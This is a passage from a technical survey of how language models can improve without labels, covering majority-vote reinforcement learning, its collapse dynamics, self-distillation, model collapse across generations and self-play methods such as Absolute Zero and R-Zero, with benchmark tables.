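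The model remained stable for all 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. The researchers repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds. The model stayed stable even when nearly all the initial votes on its 32 training problems were wrong, and it improved on AIME and AMC.

He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers with small, local changes to its weights, while a large set forces changes that affect everything it does. After training on 32 problems, the model's answers had drifted less than half as far from the original model's as after training on 512. GRPO may also help keep training on a small set stable, because the model learns nothing more from a question once all its answers agree, which soon happens with a small set.

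These results favour using TTRL on small test sets, as it was originally used. The model trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved and then levelled off without collapsing.

The time to collapse also varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200, while a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning remained stable. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to test which models are worth training, and say this takes little compute and no labels. But they define collapse by comparing the model's rewards with the true ones, so measuring it their way does require labels.

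### When a wrong vote gives a useful reward

Voting can help even when many of the majority votes are wrong. On AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues found that only 37% of the initial majority votes were right, yet 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The model's mistakes were scattered, so when the vote was wrong, other wrong answers often differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0, which they call a "lucky hit".

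The 92% makes the signal look better than it is. Suppose the right answer is 12, and a model's ten answers are 7, 7, 12 and seven different mistakes. The vote picks 7, and seven of the ten rewards are correct, since the other mistakes rightly get 0. But GRPO gives each 7 an advantage of +2 and every other answer, including 12, an advantage of −0.5, so the model learns to give the wrong answer to this question.

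Wilson and colleagues explain why this may do little harm. A batch often contains several hundred questions, and a training step adds up the changes from all of them and applies the total to one set of weights. In their measurements, a question's own answers caused less than 1% of the change in what the model would write for that question. The harm therefore depends on how the errors from all the wrong votes add up.

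Suppose that training on the true answers would move the model one unit in a useful direction for every question, but one vote in five is wrong, and each wrong vote adds an error one unit long. If the mistakes are unrelated, such as a dropped minus sign in one question and a misread diagram in another, the errors point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, so the length of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. If the mistakes all come from one habit, such as rounding down, the errors point the same way and the length of their sum grows in proportion to their number.

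| Questions in the batch | Useful movement | Total error, unrelated mistakes | Total error, one shared habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4.5 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 45 | 2,000 |

As the batch grows, the error shrinks from 4.5% to 0.45% of the useful movement if the mistakes are unrelated, but stays at 20% if they come from a shared habit.

To find out which case applies, Wilson and colleagues calculated updates for five Qwen and Llama models, using different rewards on the same answers. They compared the updates' directions by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Even two updates from true answers differ if they come from different questions. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine between two such updates was 0.61, and the cosine between a majority-vote update and a true-answer update was 0.60. After correcting for this variation between questions, the researchers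 estimated that the cosine between majority-vote and true-answer updates was about 1 for all five models, which means the errors from wrong votes had almost no shared direction.

In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The update from the whole batch would still have made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

They also flipped some of the true labels to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. In theory, flipping a random share ε of the labels multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. Flipping 30% should therefore shorten the update to 40% of its original length, and the measurements matched this. When the researchers instead chose which labels to flip by the length of the answer, flipping 20% reduced the cosine between the resulting update and the true-label update to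 0.29, and flipping about 31% made it slightly negative.

By the same measure, self-certainty is a worse reward than a majority vote, because it favours confident answers on every question. Its cosine was 0.90 on a small Qwen model, or 0.97 after correcting for answer length. On two Llama models, it was only 0.76 to 0.79 even with the correction.

### True answers still end ahead

Training on majority votes gave a different result from training on true answers, although the results might be expected to match if both rewards push the model the same way. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward, using the same questions, and tested it on MATH-500.

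| | Untrained | Majority vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy of single answers | – | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Accuracy of a vote among 64 answers | 74.7% | 77.2% | 84.5% |

Rewarding the majority answer and rewarding the correct answer led to similar accuracy on single answers, but rewarding the correct answer improved the accuracy of the majority vote much more. Majority-vote training mainly made the model give its most common answer more often, and did less to change which answer was most common.

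Training did correct some wrong majority votes. Of the 134 hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority before training, and 13 of these had a correct one after 20 steps, about three times as many as chance variation would explain. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on others. This is also how TTRL can do better than its initial votes.

Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap with training on true answers, so unrelated errors within a single step can't explain it. Errors from different steps were slightly similar, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for updates from true answers and 0.001 for random rewards. Over the nine steps measured, the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would have.

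### How a small shared bias can take over

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) offers an explanation of how such a bias could grow until the model collapses, and why this happens only with many questions.

In Ding's model, each of N questions has two possible answers, + and −. Let z_i be the log-odds that the model answers + to question *i*. Part of z_i is specific to the question, and part depends on a parameter that moves all the answers together, such as a preference for a certain format or number. With η as the learning rate and λ as the strength of the shared parameter, z_i changes at the rate

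dz_i/dt = (η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ² ⟨F⟩.

F is the push from the majority vote towards whichever answer is ahead, and ⟨F⟩ is its average over questions. With three samples per question, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where *p* is the probability that the model answers +.

The first term sharpens the answer to each question separately, and it weakens as N grows because training is split across more questions. The second term doesn't shrink with N, because every question contributes to the shared parameter. If half the questions favour + at the start and half favour −, their contributions cancel and ⟨F⟩ is zero. Random sampling soon creates a slight imbalance, say towards +. The shared parameter then moves all the questions towards +, which increases ⟨F⟩ and moves them further in that direction.

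A question that has already settled firmly on − resists this pull, so the outcome depends on which process is faster. With few questions, each one settles before the bias has grown. With many, they remain undecided for longer, and the bias can sweep them all to the same answer. The critical number of questions is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain.

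In one set of simulations with λ = 0.1, the threshold was about 536 questions. Above it, accuracy fell from 80% to chance (50%), while nearly every answer earned the full reward. The threshold is close to the point where He and colleagues saw collapse begin, but the match is a coincidence because Ding chose λ rather than measuring it in a language model.

Ding also trained a small neural network, without true labels, to judge which half of a six-digit sequence had the larger sum. It collapsed more often with more training examples. A version built without a shared direction never collapsed until Ding added one back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in small networks, but predictions based on the untrained network were on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse.

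Wilson and colleagues' findings are compatible with Ding's because they cover different timescales. In the early steps, errors from wrong votes have almost nothing in common, so the model improves about as fast as it would with true answers. But a small shared error can reinforce itself over many steps. Wilson and colleagues trained for 20 steps, while the most stable run by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 before it collapsed. Ding's theory would predict the slightly faster accumulation of errors in the short runs, though an effect this small could have other causes. Neither Wilson and colleagues nor Ding followed the shared error in a pretrained language model until it collapsed, so the connection is plausible but untested.

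The two papers lead to different advice. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied questions, since mistakes on repeated questions may accumulate. According to Ding's theory, a small set is safer, as He and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from the goal, since a model can remain stable on 32 questions without learning much from them.

### Weak models

*You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

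| Weights | Untrained | True answers | Intuitor | TTRL | Easy problems first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.4% | 33.8% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 32.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8% | 57.4% | 47.0% | 53.6% | 54.2% |
| 3 billion | 54.2% | 64.4% | 59.6% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
| 7 billion | 58.2% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 74.0% |

The smallest model improved when its rewards were based on true answers but collapsed completely with TTRL. Early in training, its samples often contained no correct answer, so the majority vote was wrong. Zuo and colleagues had argued that rewards can be more accurate for weak models because their mistakes are more scattered. The collapse suggests that correctly giving wrong answers zero reward is not enough if the answers that do get rewarded are almost always wrong.

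A model with a low starting score can still improve a lot, though. With TTRL, the model with 1.5 billion weights rose from 3.8% to 53.6% on MATH-500. It could already solve 55.3% of the easier school problems in GSM8K, so its low starting score may have had more to do with the form of its answers than with its ability.

The last column shows Roy and colleagues' own method, which starts with easy problems, gradually adds harder ones, and skips any question on which no two answers agree. It rescued the smallest model on MATH-500, although that model's GPQA score fell from 28.8% to 22.7%. A language model also added problems to the training set at chosen difficulty levels, so part of the benefit may come from better training material.

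### Confident mistakes

Average scores can hide questions on which a model gets worse. Lin and colleagues followed individual problems through TTRL training, using three models and two benchmarks. The models became more consistent on 44.5% of the problems, which they could already solve, and got worse at 21.6%. They learned to solve only 0.7% of the problems.

The losses were concentrated in the weakest model. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at 53.8% of the problems, while Qwen3-4B got worse at only 0.8%. Many of the losses must have been small, because Llama's overall score still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The share of problems learned looks much lower than in Wilson and colleagues' study, where 13 of 66 wrong majorities were corrected. But the two studies used different models and definitions, and Wilson and colleagues tested problems outside the training set.

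On problems that Llama eventually lost or never solved, the right answer won about 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues found that the vote often switched between answers early on, then settled, and rarely recovered if it settled on a wrong one. The rate of switching dropped before accuracy did, so tracking it could provide a warning without labels.

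Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons for a wrong majority vote. The model's most common answer may be right but lose by chance in a small sample, or it may itself be wrong. Taking more samples helps only in the first case, as the table shows for a question with two possible answers.

| How often the model is right | Chance of a wrong vote with 5 samples | Chance of a wrong vote with 25 samples |
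|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 15% |
| 40% | 68% | 85% |

### Proposed remedies

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, added a second check by the same model. They had observed that, with TTRL, the share of correct rewards for a small Qwen model fell from about 95% to 80% as its answers became more alike. CoVerRL tries to remove wrong votes before the model learns from them:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and a program takes the most frequent answer.
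2. The same model, now acting as a verifier, reviews several solutions that reached this answer. The system keeps the problem for training only if most of the reviews are favourable.
3. The verifier learns to accept solutions with the most frequent answer and reject those with the rarest one.
4. When the verifier rejects a solution, the model tries to correct it, and training rewards corrections that match the vote.

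This loop gets no external feedback, so if the most frequent answer is wrong, the verifier learns from a false label. The method relies on the vote being right often enough for the verifier to learn what sound reasoning looks like and apply that to other problems. This seems to have worked. For the small Qwen model, the verifier's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 55.8% to 81.2%, and over 90% of the rewards stayed correct. On average across four benchmarks, three models scored 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with TTRL on their first attempts, and 4.7 to 5.9 points higher after correcting their answers.

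SCOPE, the method in *Beyond Majority Voting*, gives more weight to votes from solutions that the model wrote with high confidence. Two confident solutions that agree can therefore outvote three hesitant ones that agree on a different answer. SCOPE also divides the solutions into groups that can have different targets, which preserves a wider range of answers. Qwen3-8B averaged 62.2% with SCOPE, compared with 58.2% with TTRL. The weighting can't help when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

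TTRL-Guard, from Lin and colleagues, monitors how often the vote on each problem changes. While the vote is unstable, it reduces the reward and gives a small reward to common minority answers. If the vote on a contested problem later settles, it skips many of the updates on that problem. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, TTRL-Guard reduced the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

Lin and colleagues also ran the three methods under the same conditions. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

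| Model | TTRL | CoVerRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 27.6% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | 43.3% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6% | 58.0% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

CoVerRL beat TTRL by 3.5 points on the Llama model, close to its 3.2-point lead on first attempts in the original paper, but by only 1.0 and 0.4 points on the two Qwen models. Gaps of a point or two are weak evidence, because half of each average comes from two competitions with 30 questions each, and the researchers may have tuned their own method more carefully than the others.

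Other remedies change the reward. Wen and colleagues reward answers that would require only a small change to the model's weights, as measured by the gradient. On Qwen2.5-7B, this method beat Intuitor by 3.3 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. Without a correction for length, the answers grew very long and accuracy collapsed.

Ding tried to prevent collapse with a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across all the questions. This worked in the simulations, but not in the small network. The network kept giving both answers equally often, but it sorted the questions by a pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

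Wang and colleagues (2026) address only majority votes that are wrong by chance. Their method makes more cautious updates when the samples disagree, and it matched or beat the strongest other method in 24 of 30 comparisons. It doesn't correct confident mistakes, because without outside information a firm majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer.

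## Can a model learn by imitating its own outputs?

Label-free reinforcement learning uses a model's votes or confidence as a reward. A simpler option, called self-distillation, is to fine-tune the model on its own outputs as if they were worked examples. In ordinary distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate a better one (the teacher). In self-distillation, both start as the same model, so a student that perfectly matched its teacher's ordinary answers would end up unchanged.

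The teacher therefore needs some advantage. It can discard its worse answers, generate its answers with different sampling settings, or be given information the student lacks.

### Copying the majority answer

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, on its own solutions. The model wrote 32 solutions to each training question, and the researchers kept every solution that reached the most common answer.

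One question asks what a family spends on a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses with a 20% tip. Two sample solutions give $108. A third leaves out the appetiser and gives $96, so the vote excludes it from the training data.

| GSM8K accuracy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer with reasoning | 56.5% | 73.5% |
| Majority vote among 32 answers | 74.4% | 82.1% |

After training, a single answer was almost as accurate as a vote among 32 answers had been before. The paper's headline figures, 74.4% before training and 82.1% after, both use voting, so they understate the gain for a user who asks only once. The model also improved on six other benchmarks whose questions it had not trained on.

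When the most common answer was wrong, it did limited harm because relatively few solutions tended to agree on it. If 30 of the 32 solutions to a question agreed, all 30 went into the training data, but if only eight agreed, only those eight did. The procedure did not use the correct answers to the questions, although people had written the worked examples in the prompts.

### Copying answers that pass a self-check

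A vote needs answers that a program can compare. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had the model check each solution instead. For each question, a Qwen3 model wrote eight solutions and put each one through three checks:

1. The model guesses the question from the solution, then judges whether the guess matches the real question.
2. It looks for errors of fact and logic.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct.

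The model ran each of the three checks five times, and a solution entered the training data only if all 15 verdicts were favourable. This can turn a weak judge into a strict filter. Suppose a single verdict is favourable for 98% of correct solutions and 80% of wrong ones. If the verdicts were independent, 74% of correct solutions would pass all 15, but only 3.5% of wrong ones would. In practice the verdicts are not independent, and a mistake the model can't detect may pass every time.

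| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT (mathematics) | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 50.8% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5% | 41.9% |

The average gain in mathematics was 8.4 points across two competitions. The abstract's figure of 16.7 is the sum of the two gains. When the model only had to say whether each solution was correct, the average gain was 4.9 points, so the design of the check mattered. The filter mattered too, because training on unfiltered programs made the model worse at programming.

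Lee and Liang also applied the same checks to the original model's answers when it was used, which took up to 168 calls to the model per problem. The trained 4-billion-weight model, for which the checking was done during training, did slightly better in mathematics with a single call.

These results are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers compared settings on the same benchmarks they used for the final results. They also used other benchmarks with known answers to choose which version of each model to keep. So some outside information influenced the procedure, though it was not in the training data.

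### Copying without a filter

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and did not test whether the programs worked.

The teacher's advantage came from its sampling settings. Sampling at temperature T replaces each token's probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T), so a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the temperature was 1.6. For each new token, the software kept the 20 most likely candidates, then narrowed these to the fewest top-ranked ones whose probabilities totaled at least 80%.

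The student then learned from these samples through ordinary fine-tuning, which minimises

L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_t is token *t* of the sampled solution to problem *x*. Training took 2,500 steps with 32 solutions each, or about eight passes over the data.

On the 131 problems of LiveCodeBench v6, the model's accuracy rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points. Zhang and colleagues had tuned their settings on this benchmark, which favours their method, but the same model also gained 8.5 points on an older set of 374 problems. Changing the original model's temperature alone never raised its accuracy above 43.5%.

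Their explanation starts from two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value after `if n ==`, only one token is right. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several tokens lead to good programs. The table shows how the sampling settings above would affect two invented examples.

| Position | Original probabilities | Probabilities in the training samples |
|---|---|---|
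| Lock | Right token 97%; 60 wrong tokens share 3% | Right token 100% |
| Fork | Four good tokens 40%, 25%, 20% and 12%; 60 wrong tokens share 3% | The four good tokens 35%, 26%, 23% and 16% |

The student learns to avoid slips at locks while still varying its route at forks. Changing the sampling settings alone can't do this as well, because the same temperature applies at every position. A low temperature reduces slips at locks but makes the model take the same route at most forks, while a high one varies the route at forks but causes slips at locks. In a small simulation with both kinds of position, training raised the best achievable success rate from 8.3% to 13.8%, and the temperature that achieved it from 0.64 to 2.09.

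Another experiment supports this account. The researchers raised the sampling temperature to 2.0 and removed the cut-offs, and about 62% of the samples contained no usable code. Training on these samples still raised accuracy to 48.1%. The model can't have learned much about correct programs from them, so the gain must have come mainly from the change in its token probabilities.

The result seems to conflict with Lee and Liang's finding that unfiltered programs did harm. A possible explanation is that Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with a looser cut-off, so their teacher had less of the advantage that Zhang and colleagues describe. Neither team tested this directly, and the experiments also differed in models and training settings.

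Outside competitive programming, the scores of the two 30-billion-parameter models changed little. Smaller models sometimes scored lower than before. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on AIME 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.7% to 0.3%, often because it answered mathematics questions with a block of code.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

A teacher can also be better because it knows more. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call their version on-policy self-distillation. "On-policy" means that the student trains on answers it has just written. One training step works like this:

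1. The student sees only the problem and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, sees the problem and a reference solution. It writes nothing. The software runs it over the student's answer and records which token it would have expected at each position.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.

The third step minimises the average difference between the two sets of probabilities:

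L = (1/|y|) Σ_t D_KL(p_T(· | x, s, y_<t) ‖ p_S(· | x, y_<t)),

where *x* is the problem, *s* the reference solution, *y* the student's answer, and p_T and p_S the teacher's and student's probabilities.

Suppose the problem asks for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, and the student has written "6(2) + 2 =". The student gives the next token a 70% chance of being 14 and a 20% chance of being 16. The teacher, which is given the answer, 14, assigns them 99% and 0.5%. A related version of the method scores each token by log(p_T/p_S), so 14 gets +0.35 and 16 gets −3.7. The penalty therefore falls on the token where the student goes wrong. By contrast, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

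The next table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

The "best" columns report each method's highest score on each test during training, so they overstate how well both methods perform. The saving in computation is clearer, since self-distillation needed one answer of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO needed eight of up to 16,000 tokens each.

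In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher error messages and failed tests. In one example, the student's code should list the numbers up to but not including *n*, but it includes *n*. The teacher is given the comment "Don't include n" and re-evaluates the same code. Its predictions differ from the student's at only a few tokens, around the mistake. On LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO.

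Error messages don't always help, however. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) tested the method on code for graphics processors and found a success rate of 26.3% with error messages and 30.4% without them. The results varied widely between runs, so this is weak evidence that the messages hurt, but it shows no benefit from them.

The teacher and student share weights in these experiments, but much of what the student learns comes from outside the model. For instance, Zhao and colleagues' reference solutions came from a more powerful model. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists several kinds of information that researchers have given to teachers, including some that need no outside source.

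| What the teacher sees | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| A reference solution | External: a person or another model |
| An error message or failed test | External: a computer that ran the program |
| The model's own successful attempt | Partly external: the model wrote it, but a checker identified it as successful |
| The majority answer | Internal |

### When an informed teacher does harm

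A teacher model that is given the answer tends to express little uncertainty, and a student trained on its outputs can learn to write just as confidently without having the answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how seeing the solution changes a model's writing on 100 hard mathematics problems. Without help, a 7-billion-weight reasoning model wrote 13,054 tokens per answer and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times. With a full solution in its prompt, it wrote 1,873 tokens and used such words about nine times.

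They then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct unaided answers or 800 correct solution-guided ones. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and to 20.2% after training on the solution-guided ones. Every training answer was correct, so filtering for correctness would not have prevented the damage. Some of the damage may have occurred because the solution-guided answers were much shorter, rather than because they lacked words of doubt.

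On-policy training can do similar harm. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models that reason at length, and the average accuracy of each fell by between 0.8 and 6.4 points.

| Teacher | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.2% |
| Larger model without the solution | 39.2% |
| Larger model with the solution | 35.0% |
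| Same model with the solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher stopped helping once it was shown the solution. Kaur and colleagues found that teachers that had seen the solution penalised words such as "wait" when the student reconsidered its approach. If the student gives "wait" a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 1%, the token's score is log(0.01/0.10), or −2.3. The student therefore learns not to reconsider, even though it needs to when no solution is available. The trained models matched or beat the originals when limited to 4,000–8,000 tokens, and fell behind only when they were allowed to reason for longer. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less harm.

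Zhao and colleagues, however, had improved the same 1.7-billion-weight model on the same three competitions. Their student wrote its training answers with its long reasoning mode switched off, while Kaur and colleagues left it on. When Kaur and colleagues switched it off while training Qwen3-4B, the model no longer got worse, but it didn't improve either. Other settings may explain the rest of the difference. Zhao and colleagues also found that stylistic words produced larger differences between teacher and student than mathematical ones, and they limited how much any one token could contribute.

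Another difficulty with the method, noted in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), is that information about one problem may not transfer to a student that has to work without it. A teacher that knows the answer is 14 can push the student towards 14 without showing it how to get there.

### Model collapse

Repeated copying can also erase rare answers. Suppose a model gives a correct but unusual answer 1% of the time. In 100 samples, there is a 37% chance that this answer never appears. If the next model learns only from those samples, it may never give that answer, in which case no later model can learn it from its predecessor. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for this process, in which rare material disappears first and small errors in what remains build up over generations.

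Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, demonstrated model collapse with OPT-125m, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles and had it write continuations of passages from them. Each later generation trained on the previous generation's continuations. Later generations predicted real text less well and began to produce nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage about church architecture had become a list of differently coloured jackrabbits. When each generation also trained on 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

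Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't have to discard the old data. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new data to all earlier data, including the real data. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse when the data were replaced, but not when the data accumulated.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates an average from *n* samples, and a single sample has variance σ². The first generation samples the real world, and each later one samples from its predecessor's estimate. Each batch adds an error with variance σ²/n, so after *t* generations the total is tσ²/n, which grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/t of the total and its error counts for correspondingly less. The total variance is then

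(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which stays below 1.65σ²/n however many generations there are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar limit for linear regression.

With accumulation, the training set grows every generation. If its size is instead fixed and a share *a* of each generation's set is fresh real data, the variance in the same example settles at (σ²/n) / (1 − (1 − a)²).

| Share of fresh real data | Final variance, compared with using only real data |
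|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times |
| 1% | 50 times |
| 0% | No limit |

In this example, any fixed share of outside data keeps the error from growing without limit, but a small share still leaves a large error. How much outside data is enough therefore depends on the standard. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) use a stricter standard, which is whether a model keeps improving as its training set grows. In their regression setting, even a small fixed share of generated data can stop that improvement. The condition from Zenil and colleagues, described earlier, is more permissive because it lets the share of outside information shrink towards zero.

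None of these results directly predicts what happens after one round of filtered fine-tuning. Collapse builds up over many generations, and a single round passes on only one generation's errors. In the studies that train each generation from scratch, a model learns only from its training set, so anything missing from the set is lost. A fine-tuned model starts with weights already trained on a huge amount of human writing, and a short round of training changes them only slightly. Starting with a pretrained model doesn't fully protect against collapse, however, since Shumailov and colleagues also started with one.

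Another difference is that collapse theory mostly assumes each generation copies the last one's output, mistakes included, while a filter can make the training data better than the model's usual output. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) found that selecting the better outputs could prevent the decline, even when the selection was imperfect. But a filter doesn't preserve variety. In the experiments by Song and colleagues described earlier, a model's answers became less varied within a few rounds of training on its own filtered answers.

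Simple self-distillation for code deliberately removes unlikely tokens, which is how collapse begins, but one round made Qwen3-30B-Instruct's programs more varied in a useful way. On hard problems, the chance that at least one of five attempts was right rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. Repeating the procedure could eventually remove rare but useful choices too. Zhang and colleagues didn't test for this, since they sampled only from the original model.

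## Can a model set its own problems and learn from them?

Most of the methods described so far need a supply of problems, even when they need no answers. In self-play, the model writes the problems too. One copy of the model, the proposer, invents tasks, and another, the solver, attempts them. The two can also be the same model under different prompts. Training usually updates both. AlphaZero learned in a similar way, but the rules of its board games determined who won. A problem invented by a language model comes with no such rules, so self-play methods differ mainly in how they check the answers.

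### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a Python interpreter as the check. Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees two of the three and has to supply the missing one:

- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
- Given the program and the output, it finds an input that would produce it. Any input that works counts as correct.
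- Given several inputs and outputs and a short description, it writes the program. Python then tests the program on further pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

A single model acts as both proposer and solver. As proposer, it reads six earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. For the first two kinds of task, it writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on the input to get the output. The system rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use forbidden modules or give different outputs on two runs. Because Python supplies the answer, the model can set a problem that it can't yet solve.

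The solver then tries each valid task eight times. If *s* is the share of correct answers, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s is 0 or 1.

The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward is highest (0.875) for tasks that the solver gets right only once in eight tries, and is 0.5 for tasks it gets right half the time, although Zhao and colleagues describe this reward as favouring moderate difficulty.

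### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied self-play to mathematics problems in ordinary language, where no interpreter can supply the answer. They started with two copies of the same base model and trained them in turn. Each round has three steps:

1. The proposer trains while the solver stays fixed. The solver writes ten answers to each new problem, and a program finds the most common one. If p̂ is the share of answers that match it, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|, minus a penalty for problems worded like others in the same batch.
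2. The proposer writes 8,000 problems. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree.
3. The solver trains on these problems with majority-vote rewards, as in TTRL.

The proposer's reward is highest when half the solver's answers agree. Huang and colleagues chose this point because, in theory, the solver has the most to learn where the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is greatest. That variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer, and it peaks when p is one half.

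### Three problems under the two rules

Suppose the solver writes 20 answers to each of three problems. The first is hard but clear, and half the answers agree on the correct result. The second is easy, and 19 agree. The third reads: "A shop raises a price of $100 by 20% and then cuts it by 20. What is the new price?" Ten answers treat the second 20 as a percentage and give $96, nine treat it as dollars and give $100, and one contains a mistake.

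| Problem | Agreement | R-Zero's reward | Absolute Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but clear | 50% | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Easy | 95% | 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1 | 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 |
| Ambiguous | 50% | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 | None if the two test runs give different outputs |

R-Zero's filter doesn't separate the ambiguous problem from the hard one. Both pass, and the solver learns that $96 is the correct answer to the ambiguous problem. Huang and colleagues point out that the filter removes many unclear problems because they produce very little agreement, but a problem with two plausible readings falls in the middle of the permitted range.

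In Absolute Zero, the nearest equivalent is a program whose output changes from run to run. Running the program twice can reveal this fault before the task enters training.

### Compared with human-written problems

The next table compares Absolute Zero with training on problems that people had collected, starting from the same models. The scores are averages over three programming and six mathematics benchmarks.

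| Starting model | Training problems | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-made | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 in mathematics and science | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Self-made | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 in programming | 60.0% | 28.5% | 44.3% |

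The paper's headline claim is that Absolute Zero beat the best earlier model by 1.8 points, 50.4% to 48.6%, but the two scores come from different starting models. When training started from the ordinary Qwen model, human-collected problems did better than self-made ones by the same 1.8 points. They also did better with Llama-3.1-8B, raising its overall score from 16.0% to 20.5%, compared with 19.2% for self-made problems.

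Huang and colleagues ran both self-play methods on Qwen3-4B-Base. The averages below cover seven mathematics benchmarks and three tests of general reasoning.

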